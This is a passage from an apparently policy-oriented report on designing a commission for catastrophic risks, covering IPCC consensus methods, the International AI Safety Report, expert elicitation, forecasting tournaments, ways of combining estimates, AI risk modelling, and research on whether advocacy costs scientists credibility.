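| Who can block a sentence in the summary | Governments, by refusing to agree, and in practice the authors | The chair and writers |
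| Main loss | Politically awkward findings, and time | Governments' commitment to the text |

Publishing a report without government approval has a real drawback, because governments can then ignore it without contradicting themselves. The advisory panel for the 2024 interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. But requiring approval might not have kept the United States involved, since it is also leaving the IPCC, which does require government approval.

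The AI report also relies heavily on one person's reputation. If Bengio's successor were less respected or more partisan, governments would have no vote to keep that person's views out of the published text. But the writers can report a dispute without getting the two sides to agree on how to describe it. The interim edition had a separate section for "differing views". The whole report took 75 experts six months to produce.

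### A consensus process at an AI conference

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that somebody needs to help scientists reach agreement, as well as summarising the evidence. He proposes NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He helped write the International AI Safety Report and considers it the best summary available, but he thinks its writers already have too much to do. He wrote the proposal before the UN set up its own AI panel.

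Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials. A standing working group could discuss disputed questions all year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track for papers could encourage surveys of scientists' views and analyses of why studies conflict. The conference could also hold debates and poll researchers before and after the event. He would start with technical questions that policymakers already face, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether rules should apply to models above a certain amount of training computation. A US executive order set such a threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

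Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business. He replies that its remit has always expanded and that it already accepts papers on AI policy. He expects others to say that the field is too divided, and answers that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on how to measure them.

One weakness of the plan is that NeurIPS would lack the close involvement of governments, to which Bommasani partly attributes the IPCC's credibility. The conference also depends on AI companies for much of its funding. Bommasani thinks rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this conflict of interest, but paper reviewers rarely make decisions that could cost their employers billions. A meeting of AI researchers is also a poor place to ask how societies would cope if a test failed, though it is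 a good place to ask which tests work.

Bommasani acknowledges that consensus has a drawback. IPCC authors often concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because those are easiest to agree on, and so may play down the extreme possibilities that a body studying catastrophes needs to examine. Bressler and Alstott's panel could partly avoid this problem, since it need not reach consensus. The polls may be the most useful part of Bommasani's plan, because they would show how many researchers expect an extreme outcome without requiring the rest to agree.

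### Keeping up with a fast-moving subject

A yearly report can be too slow for a field that changes as fast as AI. In October 2025, nine months after its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* began a series of short "Key Updates" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The first update reported that the length of software tasks leading AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year. A reader who relied on the January report would have badly underestimated the systems available by autumn.

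The update covered only areas with important changes and had a lighter review. Its acknowledgements list five outside researchers who commented, while the 2026 edition lists 30 civil society groups and 18 companies as reviewers. The UN's AI panel has also added thematic briefs to its yearly report.

The IPCC also has a faster format, the Technical Paper. Experts and governments have at least four weeks to comment on a draft at the same time, and governments then get another four weeks. The authors finish the text with the bureau acting as an editorial board. Governments don't approve the wording, but a footnote can record a government's differing view. A Technical Paper may draw only on material already in IPCC reports, so it can't bring in new evidence, even to answer a new question. This restriction makes sense for a body whose authority comes from its full assessments, but it would make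 the format useless for reports on AI, where new evidence is usually the reason for writing.

Several organisations could also share the work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for complementary reports by different groups, including one that national AI safety institutes would publish jointly once or twice a year. More reports would give busy officials more to read, and some would conflict. But if two groups with different funders and members reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence than one group's report.

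The illustrative commission covers eight dangers that change at very different speeds. It could reassess asteroids and supervolcanoes once a decade, with two full rounds of review. For AI and engineered pandemics, it would need a full report every year or two and short briefs in between. Two or three outside specialists, including at least one likely to disagree with the brief, could check each one within a few weeks. Governments could comment publicly on full reports, and the authors would have to reply, but governments would have no veto.

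Each publication should state on its cover how much review it has had. The IPCC's main reports, for example, carry a notice that governments have accepted them but not approved them in detail. The commission should also begin every brief with corrections to the previous one, because briefs that get lighter review will contain more mistakes.

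## Stating uncertainty and disagreement about unprecedented risks

There has never been an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, so nobody has past cases to count. By contrast, someone reviewing the evidence on a heart drug can add up the deaths in every trial, and a flood insurer can look up past floods.

A long period without a disaster reveals less than it seems to. In 80 years of nuclear weapons, no two countries have used them against each other. If the chance of such a war were 3.7% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be about 5%, because

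0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, 80 years without it would be almost certain. Such a record is therefore evidence against very high estimates of the risk, but it can't be used to tell a serious risk from a negligible one.

There is also little peer-reviewed research, so experts rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Toby Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions) gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that engineered pathogens would wipe out humanity by 2100. Readers compared the two sets of figures in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Existential risk is broader than extinction, but that probably doesn't explain a more than 300-fold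 gap.

### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two ways to describe certainty. One is confidence, a judgement about how well the research supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. These levels have no numerical ranges, and readers should not treat them as probabilities. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings.

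Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. Authors normally use these terms only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
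| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges for these terms overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors are not allowed to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

The scale is too coarse at the low end for catastrophic risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. A 1% chance of human extinction would mean about 80 million deaths on average, but would get the same label as a risk that governments could safely ignore. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an exact probability or a narrow range where there is enough information, but there usually isn't enough for unprecedented risks.

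The wording of a probability can also mislead people about whether experts agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments. In one, 481 people in Britain read forecasts that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Both groups took this to mean a probability of roughly 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, against 22% of those who read "a small possibility". In another experiment, readers also inferred more agreement from a plain range of 10–33% than from "unlikely". The wording made no clear difference there to how worried people were, but in a later experiment a forecast about temperature worried people more when its wording stressed that the outcome could happen. Writing "a small probability, about 1 in 200" could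 therefore help a commission avoid the appearance of a dispute, but might worry some readers more.

Even trained authors have trouble using the scales. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes complaints that authors used the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the terms remain unclear. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for two workshops on its methods, still refers to the 2010 guidance.

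### Asking experts for numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from people when there are too few data. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, describe a version called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". A commission that wanted to know about engineered viruses could use it as follows:

1. An analyst replaces the vague question "How dangerous are engineered viruses?" with one that has a definite answer, such as "What is the probability that an engineered virus will kill at least 800 million people before 2100?"
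2. The analyst recruits a varied group of experts.
3. The experts study the question and clear up what it means. Each then privately gives a best estimate, with a lower and an upper bound.
4. The analyst shows them how their answers compare.
5. A facilitator leads a discussion in which they question each other's evidence and reasoning.
6. Each expert privately gives a final estimate, and the analyst combines these with a formula.

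The private estimates matter because people in a group tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly suggest that IPCC authors each write down their own assessment before the discussion starts.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare IDEA with two other protocols. In SHELF, the group tries to agree on an estimate, while Cooke's Classical Model combines the answers mathematically. The current advice for all three is to use four to ten experts. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can distort the result, and beyond twelve, each extra person adds very little. Credentials and peer recommendations don't predict who will judge uncertain facts well, so Hanea and colleagues advise recruiting people with different knowledge and backgrounds.

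The methods have had little testing. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost every choice of method lacked empirical support. Hemming and Burgman report that IDEA improved experts' accuracy in their own fields, but both helped to develop it, and the tests used questions with checkable answers.

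Uncertainty is especially hard to express for one-off events. If an expert says that 2–6% of dams of a certain type will fail, the bounds describe uncertainty about a real frequency. It is unclear what the bounds mean when she puts the chance of human extinction at 2–6%, because extinction either happens or doesn't. Hanea and colleagues would still ask experts for bounds, in the hope that thinking about both extremes improves the best estimate, but would use only the best estimate in calculations. They admit that this effect needs more testing.

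Despite these problems, a commission may have no better option than expert elicitation. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends it as one of the few methods available when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. Elicitation also lets a commission find out how much experts disagree before anyone negotiates a text.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made numerical forecasts of catastrophic risks. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

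| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

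The format may explain some of this stubbornness. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled large teams of mostly anonymous people, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for replies. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Better discussion might have changed people's views more.

The expert group was not a neutral sample either. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics see the same narrowness in the field's membership. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

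The way researchers ask for a probability can greatly change the answer. In a related survey of the public, people who stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because they were more used to thinking about probabilities or already had considered views. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the tournament's two groups.

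The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on these short-term questions, and that both beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended current trends.

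AI progressed faster than almost everyone expected. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Green technology progressed more slowly than both groups expected. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

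Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk, so a commission can't use it to choose between the experts' estimate of 6% and the superforecasters' 1%. More questions can be checked in 2030, but the forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released and are already a poor guide to current opinion about AI.

### Combining five estimates

If five experts finish the exercise on engineered viruses with estimates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the commission could combine them in at least three ways.

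The median is the middle estimate, 1%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, or 7.3%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. This gives odds of 0.0163, or a probability of 1.6%.

A newspaper could report a risk of either 1% or 7.3% based on the same five people's estimates. For a disaster that would kill 800 million people, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save 800,000 lives on average if the risk were 1%, and about 5.8 million if it were 7.3%.

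The three methods also respond differently when one expert changes an answer or leaves.

| | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Highest estimate rises from 30% to 60% | 1% | 2.0% | 13.3% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 1% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| The expert who said 30% leaves | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. That is reasonable if one of the five understands the risk correctly and nobody knows which, because the overall chance is then the average of their five answers. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are reading the same evidence imperfectly and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But one extremely small estimate can pull it down a long way. The median resists extreme answers, even when they are right.

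The tournament provides some support for using the median forecast, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But many of the questions concerned improbable events that didn't happen. A method that discounts the most worried people will usually look good on such questions unless one of the events happens.

There may be no correct main method. To choose one honestly, the commission should decide before it sees the estimates, publish the results of the other methods alongside, and explain what each method assumes. Otherwise, whoever chooses the method could pick the one that gives the headline result they want.

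### Building models of AI risk

Experts can break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, instead of giving one probability for the whole. Nuclear engineers have done this since the 1970s. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe how far the approach has progressed for AI, mainly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its code of practice, the European Union asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are.

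The probabilities of a scenario's steps are hard to combine because the steps are rarely independent. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and an attacker using AI has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps were independent, the attack would succeed about 3% of the time. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If success at one step always meant success at the rest, the attack would succeed 50% of the time. Most current models assume independence. Estimating how the steps are related quickly becomes a large task, since five steps have ten pairs and ten steps have 45.

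Models also leave out any route to disaster that nobody thought of, so many of their risk estimates are best read as lower bounds. The models may still help a government choose between two defences, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

The hardest problem is checking the models' results, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and waiting for one would defeat the purpose. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing this with the model's assumption. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the result. These tests can reveal errors in a model but can't prove that its results are right.

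Some researchers have used language models to simulate experts, who are scarce and expensive. Some participants at a workshop were wary because the approach is new and has little evidence behind it, but there was also a strong desire to test it. The models' answers depend heavily on their training data, and AI systems would be helping to assess the dangers they pose.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage from cyberattacks but the same answer about which of three defences would prevent the most. That shared answer could be more useful to an official than either estimate. Jackson and colleagues also report that participants wanted new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, to trigger updates.

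### Does consensus hide the worst cases?

Participants at the workshop liked the idea of a body that would compare independent AI models, as the IPCC does for climate. But they thought that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates, and that it had understated how fast the climate would change.

*What lies beneath* also argues that IPCC reports lean towards "least drama" and play down the most damaging outcomes. In 2022, eleven scientists asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. One of them, Tim Lenton, said that attacks from people who reject climate science had led researchers to concentrate on the most likely outcomes and on relatively low warming (AP's *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say* (2022)). Another, Kristie Ebi, who had helped write the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty,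 compared the problem to planning before COVID-19, when health professionals discussed how a disease would spread but not lockdowns or broken supply chains.

Benjamin Preston, a RAND researcher who was a coordinating lead author on two IPCC assessments, complains that the panel has never defined catastrophic risk. In *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*, published in Modern Diplomacy, he writes that the panel's latest assessment seldom uses the word "catastrophic" in more than 10,000 pages, although thousands of studies refer to climate catastrophe or catastrophic risk. He suggests that its authors may be holding back, may lack the vocabulary, or may avoid the term because it involves a value judgement. He proposes a standard set of terms for the size of a harm, like the existing ones for its likelihood.

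These critics have found a real gap, but they haven't shown that consensus caused all of it, because a synthesis can't report research that doesn't exist. Counting how often studies mention catastrophe also doesn't show how likely one is. Luke Kemp, who led the group of eleven, thought human extinction this century highly unlikely, and he complained mainly that nobody had worked out the odds.

The IPCC's guidance may contribute to the problem, though. It encourages authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe effects, but it also tells them to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. Findings about poorly studied extremes will usually have low confidence, so an author who is short of space can easily justify leaving them out.

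The case for consensus is that officials find it harder to dismiss a finding that hundreds of scientists support, especially after governments have approved the summary line by line. Bommasani points out that IPCC authors try to reach agreement through argument rather than votes. When they fail, they can describe competing interpretations and use the IPCC's standard terms to show how uncertain they are, so in principle consensus doesn't require them to hide disagreement.

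Emphasising extremes also carries a risk. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who was not one of the eleven, supported studying catastrophic scenarios as long as nobody confused the worst case with the most likely one. Kim Cobb, another outside scientist, warned that people tend to dismiss talk of extinction as doom-mongering. A commission that opened every report with its most frightening estimate might soon lose the attention of the officials it needed to reach.

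### What the commission should publish

A panel whose members disagree can jointly report the spread of their estimates. All five virus experts could sign a statement that their estimates range from 0.1% to 30%, with one at 30% and the other four at 5% or less. This would keep much of the authority of a joint finding, and no one would have to accept a compromise figure.

Publishing all the estimates also makes it harder to hide an unusual view. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that elicitation often reveals a wider range of opinion than consensus documents report. But officials could pick whichever figure suited them, and a company could try to get a friendly expert to give an estimate at one end of the range. The commission should therefore publish each expert's reasons and interests with the estimate.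 If the expert who said 30% expects cheap gene synthesis to spread without controls, readers can then judge that assumption.

A separate minority statement is better for disagreements that aren't about numbers, such as whether a model has left out an important cause. The statement should include the number of members who support it. Otherwise, readers may assume the panel was evenly split when only one member in twenty dissented.

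A commission should sometimes give no probability. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors describe what drives a poorly understood process and how good the evidence is, without assigning a level of confidence. They can also rate a cause and its effects separately. For example, a commission might have high confidence that a large nuclear war would ruin harvests but decline to estimate the chance of such a war. This avoids false precision, but an official deciding how much to spend must still assume some probability, and may assume zero.

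How precisely a commission needs to estimate a risk's probability depends on the decision. If two measures against the same virus cost the same, and one removes 30% of the risk while the other removes 10%, the first is better whether the risk is 0.1% or 30%. The commission can recommend it without settling the probability. But it needs at least a rough range to compare the risk from the virus with the risk from an asteroid, or to say whether either measure is worth the money.

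The commission could therefore give ordinary probabilities for asteroids, which astronomers can track and count, and the full set of expert estimates for engineered pandemics. For a new technology that few people understand, it could describe how a disaster might happen and which warning signs to watch for. Its questionnaires should allow the answer "I don't know". The flame retardant experts wished they had that option, which they considered very different from having very low confidence in an answer.

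## Education, recommendations and campaigning

A commission that has finished a report on engineered viruses can use it in several ways. The mildest is to teach, for example by running a course on how laboratories make synthetic DNA and how someone could misuse it, or by briefing a health minister on the commission's estimates. It could go further and recommend that governments make DNA suppliers screen their orders for dangerous sequences. It could go further still by campaigning to get voters to demand such a rule, or by lobbying legislators to vote for a particular bill. The further a commission goes, the more it looks like one side in a dispute. The illustrative commission's tasks include both education and advocacy, so it has to decide how far to go.

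### Courses, fellowships and exercises

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, founded in 2020, grew out of an undergraduate course called "Preventing Human Extinction". Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, written when the programme was about a year old, describes conferences, reading groups and ten-week summer fellowships. Each fellow worked with a mentor on a project, such as a study of the nuclear hotline. The initiative was also seeking about $100,000 a year to employ a young researcher who would also teach one or two courses. At that rate, the illustrative commission could pay for ten such posts with a tenth of its budget.

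Founders Pledge recommended the programme to donors but warned that its effects would be slow and hard to measure. A student who takes the course at 19 may not hold an influential job for 20 years, and by then many other things will have shaped her career. Students who choose a course on human extinction are also likely to be interested in the subject already. A commission might achieve more by paying for courses in Africa or South Asia, where few people work on these risks, than by adding another one at Stanford.

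Officials have less time than students, so a crisis exercise may suit them better. The organisers write a scenario and ask officials to play their usual roles. They release news in stages and demand decisions by a deadline. A health official who has read that hospitals would run out of beds has to decide which patients to turn away. Afterwards, the organisers list the missing plans and the decisions that nobody had the authority to make.

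Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in this way in October 2016, in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. Public Health England's report concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The delay made it harder for anyone outside government to press ministers to fix these weaknesses. A commission that runs exercises should therefore get officials to agree beforehand that it will publish the lessons, except details that would help an attacker.

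### Telling politicians about research

The evidence on briefings is better. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) describe two experiments they ran with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. The larger tested whether mayors would act on research. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local instructor explained that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, went through the studies that had tested such letters, and handed out a short summary. The other 937 received no invitation.

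Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which group each one belonged to, and reached someone in 81% of them. In the group without invitations, about 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was roughly

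0.379 × 10.3 ≈ 3.9 percentage points.

A commission should base its plans on the smaller figure, because it can't make ministers attend. The estimated effect of attending is also imprecise. Its standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to almost 21 points.

The information seems to have spread within town halls. Tax officials whose mayors had attended gave more accurate estimates of the letters' effect, and Hjort and colleagues think the written summary may have helped it spread. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend as those who could, so hope of re-election was probably not the main reason for mayors' interest.

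The other experiment examined how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, changed their minds in response to research. They first estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then learn the result of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their estimates towards the study's result, although about a quarter didn't change them at all. There was little sign that officials resisted findings that contradicted their views.

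The officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but probably not by enough. One study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so under simple assumptions a perfectly rational reader would give it 11 times as much weight relative to prior beliefs. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. A commission therefore can't rely on politicians to work out for themselves which findings are well supported.

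Reminder letters are also an unusually easy policy to promote, because they are cheap and uncontroversial and bring in money while the mayor is still in office. Most measures against catastrophes cost money now and may bring no visible benefit for decades. The mayors also heard about the letters from an organisation they already trusted, and the researchers could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. A new commission may find it harder to gain access to policymakers than to explain the research to them.

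### The rule against taking positions

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) publishes research that regulators can use but takes no position on what they should do. Greenbaum explained that the board feared that if HEI took positions, people would misread its later results as mere support for them. But he also said that the institute would have failed if nobody used its work to make smarter decisions.

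A small calculation shows why the board's fear is reasonable. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a vaccine stockpile would protect against an engineered virus, and they expect a neutral commission to judge the question correctly nine times out of ten. If the commission reports that the stockpile would work, their confidence should rise to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

Now suppose that the commission has campaigned for stockpiles. People still expect it to recognise a useful stockpile nine times out of ten, but they suspect it would also approve a useless one half the time. The same report then raises their confidence only to

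0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

When a commission takes a position on a policy, its findings lose value even if the work is unchanged, because readers can't tell whether it would have admitted a mistake. Taking a position could also affect the work itself, since researchers who have spent years promoting a policy may be slow to notice that it has failed.

HEI can do without recommending policy more easily than most bodies could. The Environmental Protection Agency has a legal duty to set air standards and needs evidence to do it, so somebody will use HEI's findings even if the institute never asks. There may be no agency with a similar duty to use a report on supervolcanoes, so if the commission doesn't suggest what to do, perhaps nobody will.

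### The 9/11 Commission's campaign

The 9/11 Commission investigated the terrorist attacks of 2001 on the United States. After it officially closed, its members continued to campaign for its recommendations with private money. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Jordan Tama's book on American national security commissions, mentions the campaign. One of the commission's main proposals was a single director to oversee the country's intelligence agencies. Congress created the post in December 2004, four months after the commission closed.

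Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers, compares the commission with an earlier congressional inquiry into the same attacks. Some members of that inquiry dissented harshly from its report, and its proposals attracted little public support. The commission's members agreed on their conclusions and then promoted them at length. Dahl suspects simplicity also helped, because many Americans could reduce the commission's advice to a few ideas, such as the new director. William Webster, a former head of the CIA and the FBI, explained another panel's lack of influence by saying, "We didn't have one big recommendation to get people's attention."

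The campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of the commission's unanimity, its simple message and the country's continuing shock at the attacks, any of which might have been enough to get the law passed. The law's passage also does not prove that the advice was good. Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence, argues that the commission's reforms have achieved little, and Paul Pillar has called its work flawed and politicised. A skilful campaign can help a poor recommendation as much as a sound one, which is a particular worry for catastrophic risks because decades may pass before anyone learns whether a measure works.

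The timing of the campaign largely answers HEI's objection. The commission had no more findings to publish, so the campaign could not discredit its future research. HEI, which has published research for more than 40 years, could not have campaigned without that risk.

### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, based on a survey of 71,922 people, finds that in most countries most people want scientists to engage more in policymaking. But people who approve of this in general may stop approving when scientists recommend something they dislike, so researchers have run experiments on how people react to particular statements.

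In the best-known experiment, from 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a co-author recounted in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Different people saw different versions of the post, from a scientific finding to a call for a specific policy. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* reports that most of the 1,235 participants did not find Wilson less credible when he advocated a policy. The main exception was a call for more nuclear power stations. Kotcher concluded that climate scientists have considerable freedom to speak out.

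Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the results. But he warned scientists not to take them as permission to speak without considering the consequences, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher.

The nuclear result suggested that the particular policy matters more than advocating one. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with 2,453 Americans. Each read a newspaper opinion piece, again by Dr. Wilson, on one of four subjects. Some versions only gave information about a danger. Others added either a mild proposal to warn the public about it or a more controversial one to regulate or require something. For influenza, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was to require everyone to get a flu shot each year.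 The table shows how each proposal changed Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with information alone.

| Subject | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Only one of the eight proposals clearly hurt him, the one about compulsory vaccination, which a commission on catastrophic risk might well have to discuss. The survey took place in 2015, before COVID-19 made vaccination much more divisive in the United States, so the penalty could be larger now.

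Advocacy can also make a scientist seem more credible without motivating readers to act. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 996 Dutch people read about the climate benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral text, and the others read one in which the scientist urged everyone to remove their tiles. Readers of the second text found him more credible, mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action. The advocating scientist also mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden, which may have impressed readers more than his advice did. Garden tiles are also a fairly uncontroversial subject, and a scientist who called for a halt to some kinds of virus research would probably meet more resistance.

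### Party politics and protest

Taking sides between political parties is much riskier. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang later surveyed about 4,000 Americans and told roughly half of them, chosen at random, about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal and scientists in general less than those who did not, and they were less likely to ask for the journal's articles on COVID-19 vaccines when offered them. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's mind about either candidate. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang stresses that the endorsement polarised trust.

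*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) found a similar penalty for individuals. In the study, 1,700 Americans rated invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Scientists who posted strongly Republican views were rated 39% less credible than neutral ones, and those who posted strongly Democratic views 11% less. The penalties for moderate views were 9% for Republican posts and 7% for Democratic ones. People mostly marked down scientists from the other side. A repeat of the experiment with another 2,000 people produced much the same results.

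In a further test, Alabrese and colleagues showed people economists who shared research on a politically charged subject without declaring a political allegiance. Republicans found these economists less credible when the research didn't fit their views. HEI's rule would not have protected the economists, because they had taken no position. A commission may therefore lose some readers just by publishing an unwelcome finding, even if it makes no recommendations.

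Protest has also had a drawback in recent experiments. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, had Americans read about two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In their first study, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. Readers rated the activist as slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, but agreed with both scientists about equally.

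In the second study, 636 people read profiles of two scientists, one after the other. Police had arrested the activist for helping to block a railway, while the other scientist only taught and did research. The gap in trust in their expertise grew to 0.63 standard deviations, and trust in the activist's whole field fell by 0.25. Readers still rated the activist quite highly but were less inclined to act on the message. Because everyone read both profiles, the activism may have stood out more than it would in ordinary life.

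It is unclear whether protest achieves enough to justify even a small loss of credibility. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), an experiment with 2,856 Americans, found that a scientist endorsing or joining a protest did not reduce public support for oil and gas drilling. Scientists who joined were no less credible than those who only endorsed the protest, but the experiment included no scientist who stayed out of politics altogether, so it can't show whether endorsing and joining both reduce credibility.

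The evidence is mixed. *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from several countries. Lancaster University's summary of the review, *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, reports no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or damages credibility, and describes the effects as usually modest. Most individual results fit this description if recommendations, party politics and protest are considered separately. Recommending a policy does little damage to credibility unless the policy is contentious, while endorsing a candidate does considerable damage and achieves almost nothing.

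Most of these experiments measured how the public reacted to one scientist within a few minutes. A commission would make recommendations for years, mainly to officials, and small losses of trust might add up or fade over that time. It also has to keep the respect of other researchers. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt a scientist's objectivity. A commission that relies on unpaid authors should take the second fear seriously, since some specialists may refuse to write for one that also campaigns.

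### Would a global panel polarise the subject?

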